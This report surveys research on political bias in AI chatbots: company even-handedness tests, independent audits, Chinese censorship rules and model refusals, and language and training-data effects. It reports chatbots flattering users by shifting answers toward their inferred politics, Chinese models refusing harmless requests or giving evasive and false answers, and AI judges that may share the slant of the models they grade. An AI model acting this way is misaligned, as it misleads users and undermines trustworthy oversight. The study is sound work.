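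Companies have much better access to real conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that most people who asked about the election wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. A test that mainly demanded opinions would therefore misrepresent how these users talk about politics. However, the app is closed to under-18s, so these users are adults. School pupils probably ask for persuasive essays more often, since teachers set them.

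### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

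A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user has not asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. It says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

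OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If 5% were political, up to 0.2% of those could show signs of bias, which is still low. But the estimate depends on how well the grader recognises bias, and OpenAI does not say how high a score counts as a sign of bias.

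The test covers American English and leaves out web search. The Decoder notes that it also rests on OpenAI's own definitions, and Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, complains that OpenAI never really defines bias. That is a little harsh, since the five faults amount to a working definition. But four of them concern how the chatbot treats the user, whether it offers opinions and whether it answers at all. Only the other one, one-sided coverage, would apply to a calm, polite answer that left out half the argument, and pupils are least likely to notice that kind of slant.

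OpenAI has not published comparable scores for its 2026 models. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers readers to the 2025 test.

### Anthropic's test and its successors

A month after OpenAI, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of matched prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and counted a pair as even-handed if both answers engaged with the request and were similar in depth and strength of evidence.

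| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The small differences among the top scores mean little, as Anthropic acknowledges. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic tested the model without a system prompt, and it had found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. But Gemini also had no system prompt and came first, so the missing prompt may not explain GPT-5's lower score.

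Anthropic scored refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views separately from even-handedness. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused. A model can therefore be even-handed by Anthropic's measure while most of its answers give only the side the user asked for. That is reasonable when a pupil has to write a speech for one side of a debate, but a pupil who reads only that answer won't see the opposing view.

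The test also covers only one answer to one short prompt. Pupils often ask follow-up questions, and a chatbot that starts out balanced may drift towards the user's view over ten exchanges.

Anthropic has used the method on its newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports 98.3% on the same number of pairs without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, mainly because the newer model treated requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion more fairly. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Later that month, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

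By October, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 of its own mirror-prompt pairs. A judge model from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is encouraging but proves little, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

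A score of 99% leaves the test almost no room to show improvement or to distinguish between good models. The prompts have been public since 2025 and Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed, so some of the rise may reflect practice on similar requests and might not carry over to pupils' questions.

### Companies and AI judges grading their own standard

Each company wrote the definition, chose the questions, picked the judge and decided when to publish. Both also had reasons to want a good result. Fortune observed that Anthropic publicised its neutrality during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". A federal order had already set neutrality conditions for AI the government buys.

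The scores could still be accurate. Anthropic ranked two competitors' models above its own, which is some evidence against rigging, and it released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun the test. It has also asked three outside groups, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression and political conversations. But rerunning a company's test can only check its results, not whether the company chose the right standard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's headline scores also don't show whether the remaining bias leans left or right.

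An AI judge, like an AI rater in post-training, may also share the slant of the model it grades and treat the same loaded phrase as neutral. Anthropic compared its judge with others and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. When most pairs pass, much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two graders who each passed nine in ten pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Even judges that agree more often than chance could be making the same mistakes.

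Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two AI judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the judges, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Adding a third AI judge would not settle whether a polite sidestep counts as even-handed, because that depends on how even-handedness is defined.

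A better check would be to give the judge answers with a known slant, some to the left and some to the right, and see whether it detects both equally often. People from each side could write these answers, and some should be slanted only by what they leave out. OpenAI did something related when it used reference answers to validate its grader, but those answers illustrate a standard that its own staff wrote.

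## Which way do today's chatbots lean?

In outside tests using American political questions, most leading chatbots have given more left-leaning than right-leaning answers. The lean varies widely in size between models and largely disappears in a very large test that used Swedish questions. Chatbots also answer conservatives differently from progressives, so one overall score may not describe what a particular user reads.

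### What the main audits found

Researchers were reporting a left lean within a year of ChatGPT's release, though not always on good evidence. TechSpot corrected its story about a 2023 paper after two Princeton computer scientists found that the paper had tested an outdated model not associated with ChatGPT. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), David Rozado gave 24 models eleven political quizzes in 2024, and most came out left of centre. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing models, gave leading models 2,500 political statements in 2025 and placed all the models left of centre.

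The best picture of that period comes from Andrew Hall's study with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Then 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those of Musk's xAI. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

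Raters were reacting to answers like one on the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer recommended abolition because it "promotes fairness", and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, raters saw less slant and trusted the answers more. Companies could therefore have removed some of the lean with a line in the system prompt.

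In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer models. It used the companies' developer interfaces, gave the models no information about the user and limited answers to 30 words, according to Ainauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* It then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives these figures for four of the models.

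| Model | Left-leaning arguments only | Both | Right-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Arya, gave only left-leaning arguments 70% and 50% of the time, respectively. The right-wing platform Gab offers Arya and advertises its "conservative principles". GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, so the Post must have asked only about 30 questions. Claude and Grok differ by one answer in the first column, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is much too large to be due to chance.

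The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues in Denmark tested several models in February and March 2026, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked the models to respond to statements from tests that help Danish voters compare candidates. The answers placed all the models at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

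Brandl's team also created fictional voters from real candidates' responses and asked chatbots to recommend a party to each one. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. A left lean alone would not make a chatbot recommend Liberal Alliance too often, so a model's own quiz position is a poor guide to the advice it gives. Similarly, Sakhawat (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model's ideological test scores did not significantly predict its errors in classifying political text.

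The Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), was led from Chalmers University of Technology and is much larger. It gave chatbots writing tasks on 107 proposals, most of them from popular Swedish voter guides. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a five-step scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it. When the prompt did not say whether the proposal was good or bad, at least half of GPT's texts were neutral or balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. The same was true of Gemini on 43 issues, Claude on 31 and Grok on 9.

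Grok also differed in which proposals it supported. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), it scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On creating a third legal gender, it scored −0.46, while the others averaged +0.83. It also supported jailing children and deporting people for minor offences more strongly than the others did. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Grok's texts reflect Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own politics. That explanation fits the texts, but they aren't enough on their own to establish how Grok came to write this way.

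### Why do the audits disagree about ChatGPT?

The Post found OpenAI's model the most one-sided of six, and the Chalmers team found it the most balanced of six.

| | Washington Post | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, dated May 2026 |
| Questions | About 30, on American politics | 107 proposals, in Swedish |
| Length of answer | Up to 30 words | Up to several hundred words |
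| Balanced answers | 17% of answers | At least half of texts on 72% of issues |

Differences in model version don't explain the conflicting results for DeepSeek, because both teams tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It leaned heavily left in the Post's test but had no significant party preference in the Swedish test. Model version may explain the difference for OpenAI, since the label "GPT Chat Latest" can point to different models over time and may not have referred to GPT-5.5.

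The two teams also used different standards. The Post checked whether each answer gave both sides, while the Chalmers team compared each model's average positions with those of the parties. One-sided texts that point in different directions can cancel out when averaged. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, yet ended up almost equally far from the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in distance were not statistically significant. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a model that scored zero on every issue would come out closest to whichever party held the mildest positions.

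This helps explain why the Danish and Swedish universities drew such different conclusions from models that landed near the Social Democrats in both countries. It doesn't explain the ChatGPT results, since a text the Chalmers team labelled balanced would probably have counted as two-sided for the Post too.

The remaining possible explanations are the country and the task. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a similar study in the United States found all models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that Sweden's politics are further left on tax and welfare. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 backed a single-payer health system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. That position is left-wing in America but close to existing practice in Sweden.

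The 30-word limit probably also matters, because a model that gives its verdict first and its qualifications afterwards will lose the qualifications. But Gemini fitted in both sides almost every time, so the limit doesn't force a model to take sides. The most likely explanation is a combination of country and answer length, possibly with model version as a third factor. Testing one version of GPT on both sets of questions, at both lengths, would be a fairly easy way to settle it.

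Another problem with the Swedish figures is that the paper's example of a neutral prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already asks for one side. Prompts like this may be why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. They may also explain why the five models other than Grok supported, on average, both creating a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Some of the one-sided texts are therefore better described as following instructions than as showing political slant. GPT's balance is more impressive if it stayed balanced despite such prompts, though the researchers had not finished checking the automatic labels against human ones.

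Two chatbots showed even stronger leanings when they had less freedom in how to answer. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races. Convovo told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. Grok's searches often turned up conservative material, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of answers, so its choice of sources may account for part of its lean.

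OpenAI replied that a test through its developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that a Princeton University group put voting questions to ChatGPT through real users' accounts about a week later and found outright endorsements in 2 of 576 answers. The Princeton questions did not forbid hedging. A chatbot can apparently show a strong preference when pressed to choose yet rarely express one in ordinary use, and a pupil is more likely to ask in the ordinary way.

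The companies' own scores conflict less with the Post's findings than they seem to. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 95% for even-handedness in April 2026, and two months later the Post found that 43% of answers from Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments. Anthropic used matched requests to test whether Claude helps both sides equally well, while the Post asked questions meant to reveal what a model says when nobody has asked for a particular side.

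Some headline figures count slant together with other faults. In May 2026 Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show how many answers were slanted, or which way.

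### How answers change with the user

Most of these tests did not indicate who was asking the questions. Real users reveal something about their politics through the words they choose, and a chatbot may shift its answers towards the position they signal. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this ideological mimicry in *Framing the Narrative*. They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

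The researchers first changed only the loaded words in a question, asking, for example, about "undocumented migrants" and about "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for closed models, which users can reach only through the company's services. For closed models, the rate was 7.3% when they had to pick from multiple-choice options and 1.2% when they wrote freely. Most pupils use closed models and read free text, so the 1.2% figure is more relevant to them.

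Assumptions built into a question had a larger effect. A question about immigration might start from pressure on public services or from economic growth, and the answers tended to reflect that starting point. Opposing premises moved the closed models' written answers apart by 0.70 to 1.79 points on a five-point scale. Some of that may be reasonable, since a good answer should engage with the point a user raises. But a pupil who starts from a one-sided premise is likely to get an answer that leans the same way.

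The team also gave models short biographies of invented users. Describing a user as liberal or conservative moved answers in that direction. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's age, race, gender and education had small and inconsistent effects.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, think that chatbots' tendency to agree with the user distorts audits of their political bias. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from American opinion surveys and political quizzes. Without any information about the user, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican,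 I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. Saying "progressive Democrat" instead moved the answers slightly further left, about an eighth as far as the conservative wording moved them right.

One explanation is that models infer who is asking even when they aren't told. When asked about the likely user, models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic, and on 75% of questions they predicted that this person wanted the answer Democrats favour. If this is right, part of the left lean found in audits comes from models fitting their answers to a user they assume is left-leaning.

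This argument is probably right in part. But models that already lean left have little room to move further left, which would produce the same lopsided result without any imagined professor. A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative's answer. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's description of the user's expectations may not reflect what drives its answer, and they accept that the left lean under standard prompts is real. The standard prompt may still be a fair guide for a pupil who types a bare question with no hint of politics.

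A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can use such hints in later ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts for invented users who held typical Republican or Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked about other subjects. Answers to the Republican profiles mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic profiles more often mentioned "democracy" and "global". Answers to a user with no stated views most resembled those for one of the Democratic profiles. *AI Pandering* (2026) used other models to play users with different politics who never stated their ideology. It found that ChatGPT and Grok both adapted to these users over the course of a conversation.

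Princeton's audit is the best check on whether this happens to real people. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that submitted election questions through their own accounts. It submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could subtract the chance variation between answers. Two AI models scored the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being told which ones had used memory.

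With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores are spread. An answer with memory and one without it differed by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two answers without memory did, which few readers would notice. The effect came from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed.

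The effect was larger in some individual cases. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about drug prices, memory moved the answer from −1.5 to 0, which made it less slanted by one common standard.

The effect looks much smaller than in experiments with invented users, although the scales differ too much for an exact comparison. Most people presumably talk to ChatGPT more about work or cooking than about abortion, so it has fewer clues to their politics. The audit may also understate personalisation, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and rough location even when memory is off. The Princeton figures are preliminary, but they are a better guide to what ordinary users see than a test in which the user says which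 party they support.

### The dispute over left-wing bias

American conservatives have good evidence for their main complaint, that chatbots lean left. In 2025 raters from both parties saw a left lean, and the Washington Post found the same a year later. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, even Grok leaned left. Arya's left lean is more striking, because Gab markets it as a conservative alternative.

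Some of the critics' other evidence is weaker. OpenAI's test had linked most of the bias to emotionally charged questions. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, replied that its researchers had got biased answers from entirely neutral prompts. In one, they asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more to blame for that year's government shutdown and requested a one-word answer before an explanation. The wording is calm, but a one-word answer leaves no room to say that both were. *Artificial Ignorance* (Welborn, 2026) cites a study in which the group Just Facts accuses leading chatbots, including Grok, of spreading political falsehoods. If true, this would be more serious than slant, but each claim needs checking.

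A common reply is that accurate answers can look left-wing. The Decoder objects to the Post's method because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or, in its view, with universal human rights. The point about science is fair for questions that evidence can settle, but it doesn't justify GPT-5.5 giving only arguments against the death penalty, which most Americans support, or only arguments for higher taxes on the wealthy. Both questions depend largely on values. The appeal to human rights is also weaker than it seems, because Americans disagree about which rights are universal.

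Others accept that chatbots lean but object to government pressure to correct it. The Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias". Hall, who helped to document the lean, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to define or measure such bias, or how to avoid censorship. Brookings, a Washington research institute, warns that pushing chatbots to the right to please officials would also destroy trust. It gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

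Hall also concedes that a carefully neutral chatbot may favour the status quo. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes a more modest proposal from Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who would like companies to say what values their products reflect so that "we know what we are using".

Complaints also come from the left. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to compare candidates for Congress in an Ohio district. ChatGPT listed the incumbent's achievements in office and noted that the challenger had none. This is an anecdote from a campaign volunteer, and the same pattern would also hurt a Republican challenging a sitting Democrat, so it would be a bias towards incumbents. Convovo's result for Grok is stronger evidence of a lean to the right, at least when the prompt requires a name.

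Most of the leading models tested up to mid-2026 leaned left on American questions of value, as critics say, but Gemini's results show that this isn't true of all chatbots. A left lean in a chatbot's answers also doesn't show that the company wanted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have released newer models since the Post's test, so its percentages may be out of date.

### What nobody has tested

None of these audits tested a tutoring product, used an account registered to a child or drew questions from schoolwork. The Swedish study comes closest to homework because it used essay prompts, but its topics came mainly from voter guides. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) does test AI tutors, although it examines whether they treat students differently according to characteristics such as gender or immigration background, and it uses a model to play the student.

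It is unknown whether a 14-year-old's ChatGPT account leans the same way as an adult's. OpenAI's rules for teenagers don't single out politics, which suggests that the lean would be similar. But more cautious settings might make the chatbot refuse more political questions or give blander answers. The lean of tutoring chatbots is harder to guess because their makers add their own instructions.

School questions also differ from audit questions because many contain a premise from the teacher, such as "Explain why the New Deal failed to end the Depression". If the results on premises in questions about current policy also hold for history, the wording of the homework could affect the answer more than the company's own lean does. A pupil who pastes in the question would then get a longer version of the teacher's slant. This is an inference that nobody has checked with a history syllabus.

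## How do governments' interests reach a chatbot's answers?

Most audits place chatbots on a left–right scale, which is little help on questions where governments take positions, such as whether Taiwan is a country or who should rule Crimea. A government's position can get into a chatbot's answer in four ways.

| Route | Example | Which chatbots it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Law that dictates content | China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services open to the public in China, and possibly products elsewhere that use the same models |
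| Purchasing conditions | The American order of July 2025 against "woke AI" | Models sold to federal agencies, and perhaps the same companies' public chatbots |
| A version adapted for one country | Apple's plan for iPhones in China | Products in that country |
| State media in training text | Chinese government articles copied across the web | Any model trained on web text, wherever its maker is based |

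A government can also choose a chatbot for its schools, as El Salvador did in its agreement with xAI.

### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a Communist Party list of twelve that includes patriotism, honesty and friendliness, along with democracy and freedom as the Party understands them. The content it forbids includes material that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, and an accurate answer about a famine or a massacre could break the rule on national image.

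China's government leaves the filtering to companies and then checks their work. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a 2025 campaign in which the regulator reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

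Under a Chinese technical standard from early 2024, developers were supposed to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and to make sure it refused at least 95% of them. They also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it was to refuse no more than 5% of those. To pass, a company needs a model that gives acceptable answers to many political questions, because one that refuses everything sensitive would fail.

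Newer rules deal with minors. Regulations in force since January 2024 encourage online material that promotes core socialist values and patriotism to under-18s. In 2025, the education ministry said that primary pupils should not use open-ended AI text generation on their own. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft included a special mode for minors and called for training data in line with core socialist values.

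### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

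The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models.

The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, such as a response that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model answered that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the system that blocks foreign sites. A few were plainly false, such as one that identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

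Pupils can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, and a quick search would show that the claim about Liu is false. The answer about managing the internet is more likely to end up in an essay, because every sentence in it could be true. Pan and Xu similarly argue that people who know little about the censored history lose the most, because they are looking for facts, while people who already know it often ask such questions to test the model.

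Censorship can also affect harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu checked several explanations other than government rules for the Chinese models' higher refusal rates. The gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious. A model's country of origin also made a bigger difference than the language of the question, which counts against training text as the explanation. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least often of the four Chinese models, though its academic origins could also explain that. The researchers say their study can't prove that regulation caused the differences. Seven of the nine models date from 2023,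 so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

In a more recent experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. General caution can't explain that, because the requested activity was the same.

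The Chinese models refused more often to help mobilise people than to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. This is similar to censorship on Chinese social media, where research has found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could help people organise. But the models also refused some requests for criticism that had nothing to do with organising, so they were less selective than the censors.

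Liu and colleagues are also cautious about the cause, because a model's country of origin determines its regulator but also goes with particular training data and engineering choices. The average gap between Chinese and American models also depended on which models they included. Their experiment shows that Chinese models treat China as a special case, but it doesn't show at which stage of development this begins.

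The stage at which a restriction is added matters for pupils outside China. A filter on a company's website affects only that site's users, but a restriction trained into a model still applies when other companies use the model. Liu and colleagues found the China gap even in models that anyone can download. A tutoring company in Brazil that built its product on one of these models could pass on Chinese restrictions without knowing it.

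### The toy that said Taiwan belongs to China

In December 2025 reporters bought five AI toys on sale to Americans and questioned them, mainly about physical safety, privacy and inappropriate subjects (NBC News, *AI kids' toys talk about sex*). One was Miiloo, a plush toy with a high-pitched child's voice, made by the Chinese company Miriat for children aged three and up. When the reporters asked whether Taiwan is a country, Miiloo repeatedly lowered its voice and said that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". When they asked why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a comparison that China censors, it called the remark "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful".

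It is not clear whose model produced these answers. NBC did not name Miiloo's model, and Miriat did not reply to the reporters. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, writes that Miiloo runs on DeepSeek but does not give a source. That is plausible, but other Chinese models would probably have given similar answers. A model trained to comply with Chinese law could give these answers without any political instructions from Miriat, although NBC thought the toy seemed to have Communist Party values programmed into it.

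Even a toy's label doesn't always make clear which model it uses. Another toy in the test, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, is labeled as using ChatGPT, but OpenAI told NBC that Alilo is not a customer. Best Buy Canada's listing *Jopark Ronoo Ai Interactive Plush Toy* advertises a toy that runs on ChatGPT and two Chinese models, Doubao and DeepSeek. If these models give different answers about Taiwan, the answer a child gets may depend on which one the toy uses.

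In NBC's test, a toy sold to American families gave a government's side of a territorial dispute as fact. The test can't show how common this is, because NBC reported answers about Taiwan from only one toy, and Spichak cites an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025. The reporters also chose provocative questions, and few three-year-olds will ask about Taiwan's status. Testers have understandably given more attention to other dangers. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested seven toys in 2026 and warned about sexual content and directions to dangerous objects.

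### Do models side with their own country?

DeepSeek usually sides with China's government. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine models answered questions about 24 disputed issues, with three wordings of each question. DeepSeek backed the Chinese government on all five issues that concerned China: minority rights, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands. The researchers write that it never departed from its pro-government positions, but their own counts record two changes on Xinjiang when they varied how they asked.

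Most of the other models opposed China on these issues, but Google's Gemini and a model from the French company Mistral supported China's rule over Tibet. Mistral's model also supported China's artificial islands. Nobody suspects the French government of influencing Mistral's answers. The model was one of the smaller ones tested, and it reversed its position on 11 of the 24 issues when the researchers reworded the question.

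The American models did not support their own government in the same way. All nine models, including those from OpenAI, Google and xAI, agreed that American foreign policy is imperialist. The question was blunt and used a loaded word, which may have encouraged agreement, so this isn't good evidence that the models are biased against the United States. But it is evidence against the idea that companies' chatbots always favor their own governments.

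In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe about 4,000 political figures and then to rate how favourable each description was. The first request is closer to what a history pupil would ask than a direct question about the model's opinions. Western models tended to describe people associated with liberal values, such as human rights and equality, more favourably than non-Western models did. The ratings also changed with the language of the question, and the Western models differed among themselves. Country of origin therefore explains some of the variation, but companies in the same country also make different choices.

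The same model can take different positions in different languages. Alali and colleagues tested seven issues involving countries with different languages, and the model reversed its position in 36.7% of cases when they changed the language. GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. A bilingual pupil could therefore get opposite answers from the same chatbot by switching languages.

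Models' answers also vary by language on political questions other than territorial disputes. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues gave the Political Compass quiz to seven downloadable models in 14 languages. Every model's position differed significantly between languages. Answers in English were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian, while one small model's answers in Turkish were right-wing and authoritarian. The quiz has the weaknesses Röttger's team found, but forcing a model to choose an answer would not by itself make it lean differently in Turkish and English.

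The simplest explanation for a chatbot giving different answers in different languages is that people write different things in those languages. Greek websites mostly take Greece's side over disputed islands, and a model answering in Greek draws more heavily on Greek text. This could happen without any government policy on AI, so a difference between languages isn't by itself evidence of state influence.

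### State media in the training text

Some governments shape what people write in their language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced Chinese state media from the training text to the answers of American chatbots.

CulturaX is a large public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing official websites would leave most of them.

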